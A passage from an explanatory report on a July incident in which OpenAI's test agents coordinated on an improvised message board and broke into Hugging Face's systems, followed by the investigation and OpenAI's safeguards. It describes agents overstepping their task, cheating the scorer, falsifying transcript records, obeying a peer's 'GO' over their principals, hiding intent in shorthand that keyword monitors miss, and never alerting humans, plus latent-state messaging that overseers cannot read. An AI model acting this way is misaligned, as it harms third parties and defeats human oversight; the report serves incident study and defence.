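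On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. The agents responded by adding digital signatures to important messages. By the end of the day at least 19 of them had posted keys for checking signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What the group achieved

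Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One reason is that a group can run experiments that an agent working alone has no reason to run. Some tests were likely to ruin the agent's own task, and others produced a result only after the agent's run had ended, when it could no longer use the information. On the board, agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

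One volunteer agent ran a test that it knew might crash it, and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly a discovery could spread. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Another agent reproduced it and shared the details, and the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. They divided the attack into "lanes", and a few agents assigned the others to them. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of Hugging Face machines.

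Nobody ran the same agents without a message board, so there is no direct measure of how much communication contributed, as with the Navier–Stokes run. But the evidence is better here, because the investigators could trace particular discoveries from one agent to the next.

The group also misunderstood how the test was scored. Many agents already had answers, obtained by cheating, that would have passed. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents attacked another company without improving their scores. Sharing information didn't correct the mistake because they were all relying on the same paper.

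### Why agents joined and told nobody

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
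| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined to look for something useful, and only a quarter were following an assignment.

Agents still influenced one another. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it thought it was about to do unauthorised harm. A fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation, even though its peer had no right to authorise anything.

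Agents also pressure each other to keep promises. One had agreed to an experiment that would sacrifice its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to honour the commitment, and it appears to have given in, partly for the sake of fairness. It seems to have kept a promise it should never have made, whereas agents in CooperBench often broke promises that would have helped them finish legitimate work.

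OpenAI suspects that training is partly responsible. It trains models to work with other agents through an official tool and believes the habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. In one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

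Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Others had odd limits on what they would do. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to request access, but first asked the group for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems.

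None of the agents alerted a human. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases where an agent even considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it, since they had no user to write to, and they didn't look for one. A few treated the message board as the proper authority. One asked the board for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs.

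A missing channel may therefore explain part of the silence. An easy test would be to give half of the agents in a similar evaluation a tool for contacting a person. If those agents rarely used it, the main cause would be the models or their instructions.

### The limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They mainly studied the events of 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. They also couldn't question the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol powered most or all of the rest.

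They started with about 80 transcripts and later had about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set had about 1,300. To check how complete it was, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for another six. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

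Some of the remaining records were unreliable because agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Timestamps are needed to work out which agent influenced which, and they need to be stored where the agents can't access them.

### Using AI to read what agents write

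The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. At 30 seconds each, one person could read them in about 530 hours, or 13 working weeks. But Wijk and colleagues found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, most of which was in the transcripts. These often ran to many millions of tokens each. If the average was only two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly two billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time.

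The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to read and often buried the most important findings. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time wouldn't have made most of these errors.

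GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying about what it had read, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. As with other correlated checkers, a model that tends to excuse a kind of behaviour in itself may also excuse it in another agent's transcript.

In one case, the investigators' first search for deception missed the falsified records, which they found only in follow-up work. They then added a search for that kind of tampering. A live monitor would have had to detect the tampering without a search designed to find it.

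OpenAI is more optimistic about monitoring. It reports that its current system, which reads chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI used this incident to improve its methods for detecting such behaviour, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

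### People saw the messages

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the message boards before the attack on Hugging Face:

- In late May a team observed an agent using an earlier message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders connected it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
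- On 4 July heavy use by agents brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which erased the board as a side effect.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. A day later, agents had a new board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the board or understand why the communication mattered. Some people at OpenAI knew about the messages, but the information didn't reach the people who had to decide whether to restart the tests.

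Even the alert that finally led to the discovery, on 19 July, came from unusual activity involving credentials. Nobody had been reading the board.

### Shorthand and messages made of numbers

The agents on the board wrote in compressed English. When the owner of the missing file came back, its reply included "I_HOLD_writes_monitorTarget". Judging by the surrounding messages, this probably means that the agent would make no changes for now and would keep watch. A reader who saw only this message could also take it as a claim to the sole right to make changes.

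Ordinary words also took on new meanings. "Poisoned" described an agent that had already seen its answer by cheating, and "causal" described a scorer that checked how an agent had found its answer. A monitor that searched for words such as "cheat" would have missed messages like these. The board's limit on message length probably encouraged the shorthand.

You could measure this kind of drift by taking messages from the first and last days, removing the context, and seeing how much of each a reader could explain. If the later ones were harder to explain, a company could require agents to write in full sentences, though this would make their messages longer.

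Agents could also stop using words and send each other their internal states. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token it reads. To send a message in words, it has to turn this internal state into text one token at a time, and the receiving model has to compute its own numbers from that text. A token chosen from 150,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information. An internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, though much of that may be of no use to the receiver.

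*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu et al., 2025) describes a small trained network that converts one model's stored states into a form another model can use. The receiving model was about 3% to 5% more accurate than when the two exchanged text, and it answered roughly twice as fast. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou et al., 2025), agents reason in internal states and pass these on directly, so only the last agent needs to write text. This raised accuracy by up to 14.6% over the alternatives tested and made the whole process about four times as fast. Both papers used fairly small open models on standard benchmarks, so the gains may not carry over to long jobs with leading models.

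The gain in speed seems more likely to tempt companies than the gain in accuracy. But a person who opens the log of such an exchange finds only numbers. The July investigation would have been far harder with such logs, since nearly everything it established came from reading text. Asking the agents for a written summary of each exchange would help only if the summary were accurate, which would be hard to check.

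The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to monitor a model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator. A classifier can flag a pattern it was built to detect, but this reveals much less than reading what one agent told another.

For now, this kind of communication mostly suits agents run by one company. A traveller's agent and a hotel's agent would each need access to the other model's internal workings, or a converter trained for that pair of models, and A2A is designed to keep those workings private. A company that runs all the agents is therefore best placed to adopt this kind of communication, but it can also decide to keep their messages in text.

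### When each organisation has part of the record

The July incident involved two companies, and for several days neither could explain it. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI had the attackers' messages on its own systems but hadn't yet connected them to the break-in.

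On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that an OpenAI server's name had appeared in its own investigation. The two companies could not tell until then that they were probably looking at the same incident.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes such risks as ones that no single organisation can fully see, control or manage. It commissioned a report on them, which became the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The result, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share. Applied to the Beijing trip, the tiers look like this:

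| Tier | Who governs the agents | What can newly go wrong | Where the controls come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation, which can act on every agent | Failures between its own agents | That organisation | A travel company's main agent and its specialists |
| Federated | Several organisations under agreed rules | Failures from conflicting incentives | Shared frameworks | Hotels' agents on a booking platform |
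| Open | No central authority | Failures across whole populations of agents | Public infrastructure and collective action | An agent that contacts a hotel it found online |

An agent in an open environment faces new risks on top of every failure that can occur inside one company. Reid and colleagues also list several failures that resemble concerns from AI safety research. Oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene, and messages between agents can drift until people can't understand them. Groups of agents can take over shared infrastructure, or gain abilities that no single agent has and no principal approved. The last two describe what happened at OpenAI well, although the report came out on 10 August, before the detailed accounts of the incident.

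In the singular tier, a company can change or stop any agent and is the obvious party to hold responsible for the result. In the federated tier, a company can change or stop only its own agents, so it depends on rules that the members have agreed on. For example, a booking platform could require every member to record its agents' messages and hand over the records after an incident. According to the report, other controls depend on standards for identifying agents and methods for testing many agents together, both of which are missing.

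In an open environment, an organisation can restrict what its agent can do, or it can let a general-purpose agent take part and rely on governance shared by many parties. A restricted agent is much easier to take responsibility for, but a travel-booking agent limited to an approved list of hotels, for example, will miss some good ones that aren't on it.

For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act. Where nobody is, they describe the gap but don't recommend a policy, so the framework doesn't settle who should pay when a chain of agents from five companies goes wrong. It also doesn't cover direct dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the case where the boyfriend's agent gave away the surprise.

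OpenAI's case fits the tiers awkwardly. OpenAI governed all the agents involved, so this was a singular deployment, and it could stop them at any time. But the harm fell on companies that had never agreed to deal with those agents. The tier shows what an organisation could control if it were paying attention, but not whether its agents will stay within that tier.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, and by 25 July it had shut down all use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused some training of its newest models. Its later changes fall into several areas:

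- *Monitoring.* OpenAI now requires monitoring of chains of thought in all training and testing where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. The Next Web puts the cost at about 20% of the computing that the monitored models use to run.
- *Response.* The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
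- *Escalation.* OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must report and who can stop or restart a run. Unauthorised coordination between agents is on the list.
- *Isolation.* 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.
- *Documentation.* In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run. Its guidelines cover the investigation of incidents as well as technical safeguards.

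The 30-minute rule would have been fast enough in July if the alert had come early. The board received about 200 messages every half hour in its first three hours, when the attack on Hugging Face was still more than a day away. The 27 June alert also reached the right kind of people in time, but they decided to let the run continue. The rules on escalation may therefore matter as much as the monitoring.

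Isolation is still hard to guarantee. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had used its strongest models to look for holes in the new defences. The holes they found included communication across isolated tasks.

An easier measure may also help a lot. In preliminary tests that it designed after the incident, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with the harness and standing instructions that its customers get. The agents in July had neither. The result suggests that the same model can behave very differently depending on what it has been told about its limits.

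OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and either asking for clarification or stopping. This might have kept the founder from needing a message board. Other training teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That distrust has to be selective, because agents in CooperBench often failed by ignoring partners they should have listened to.
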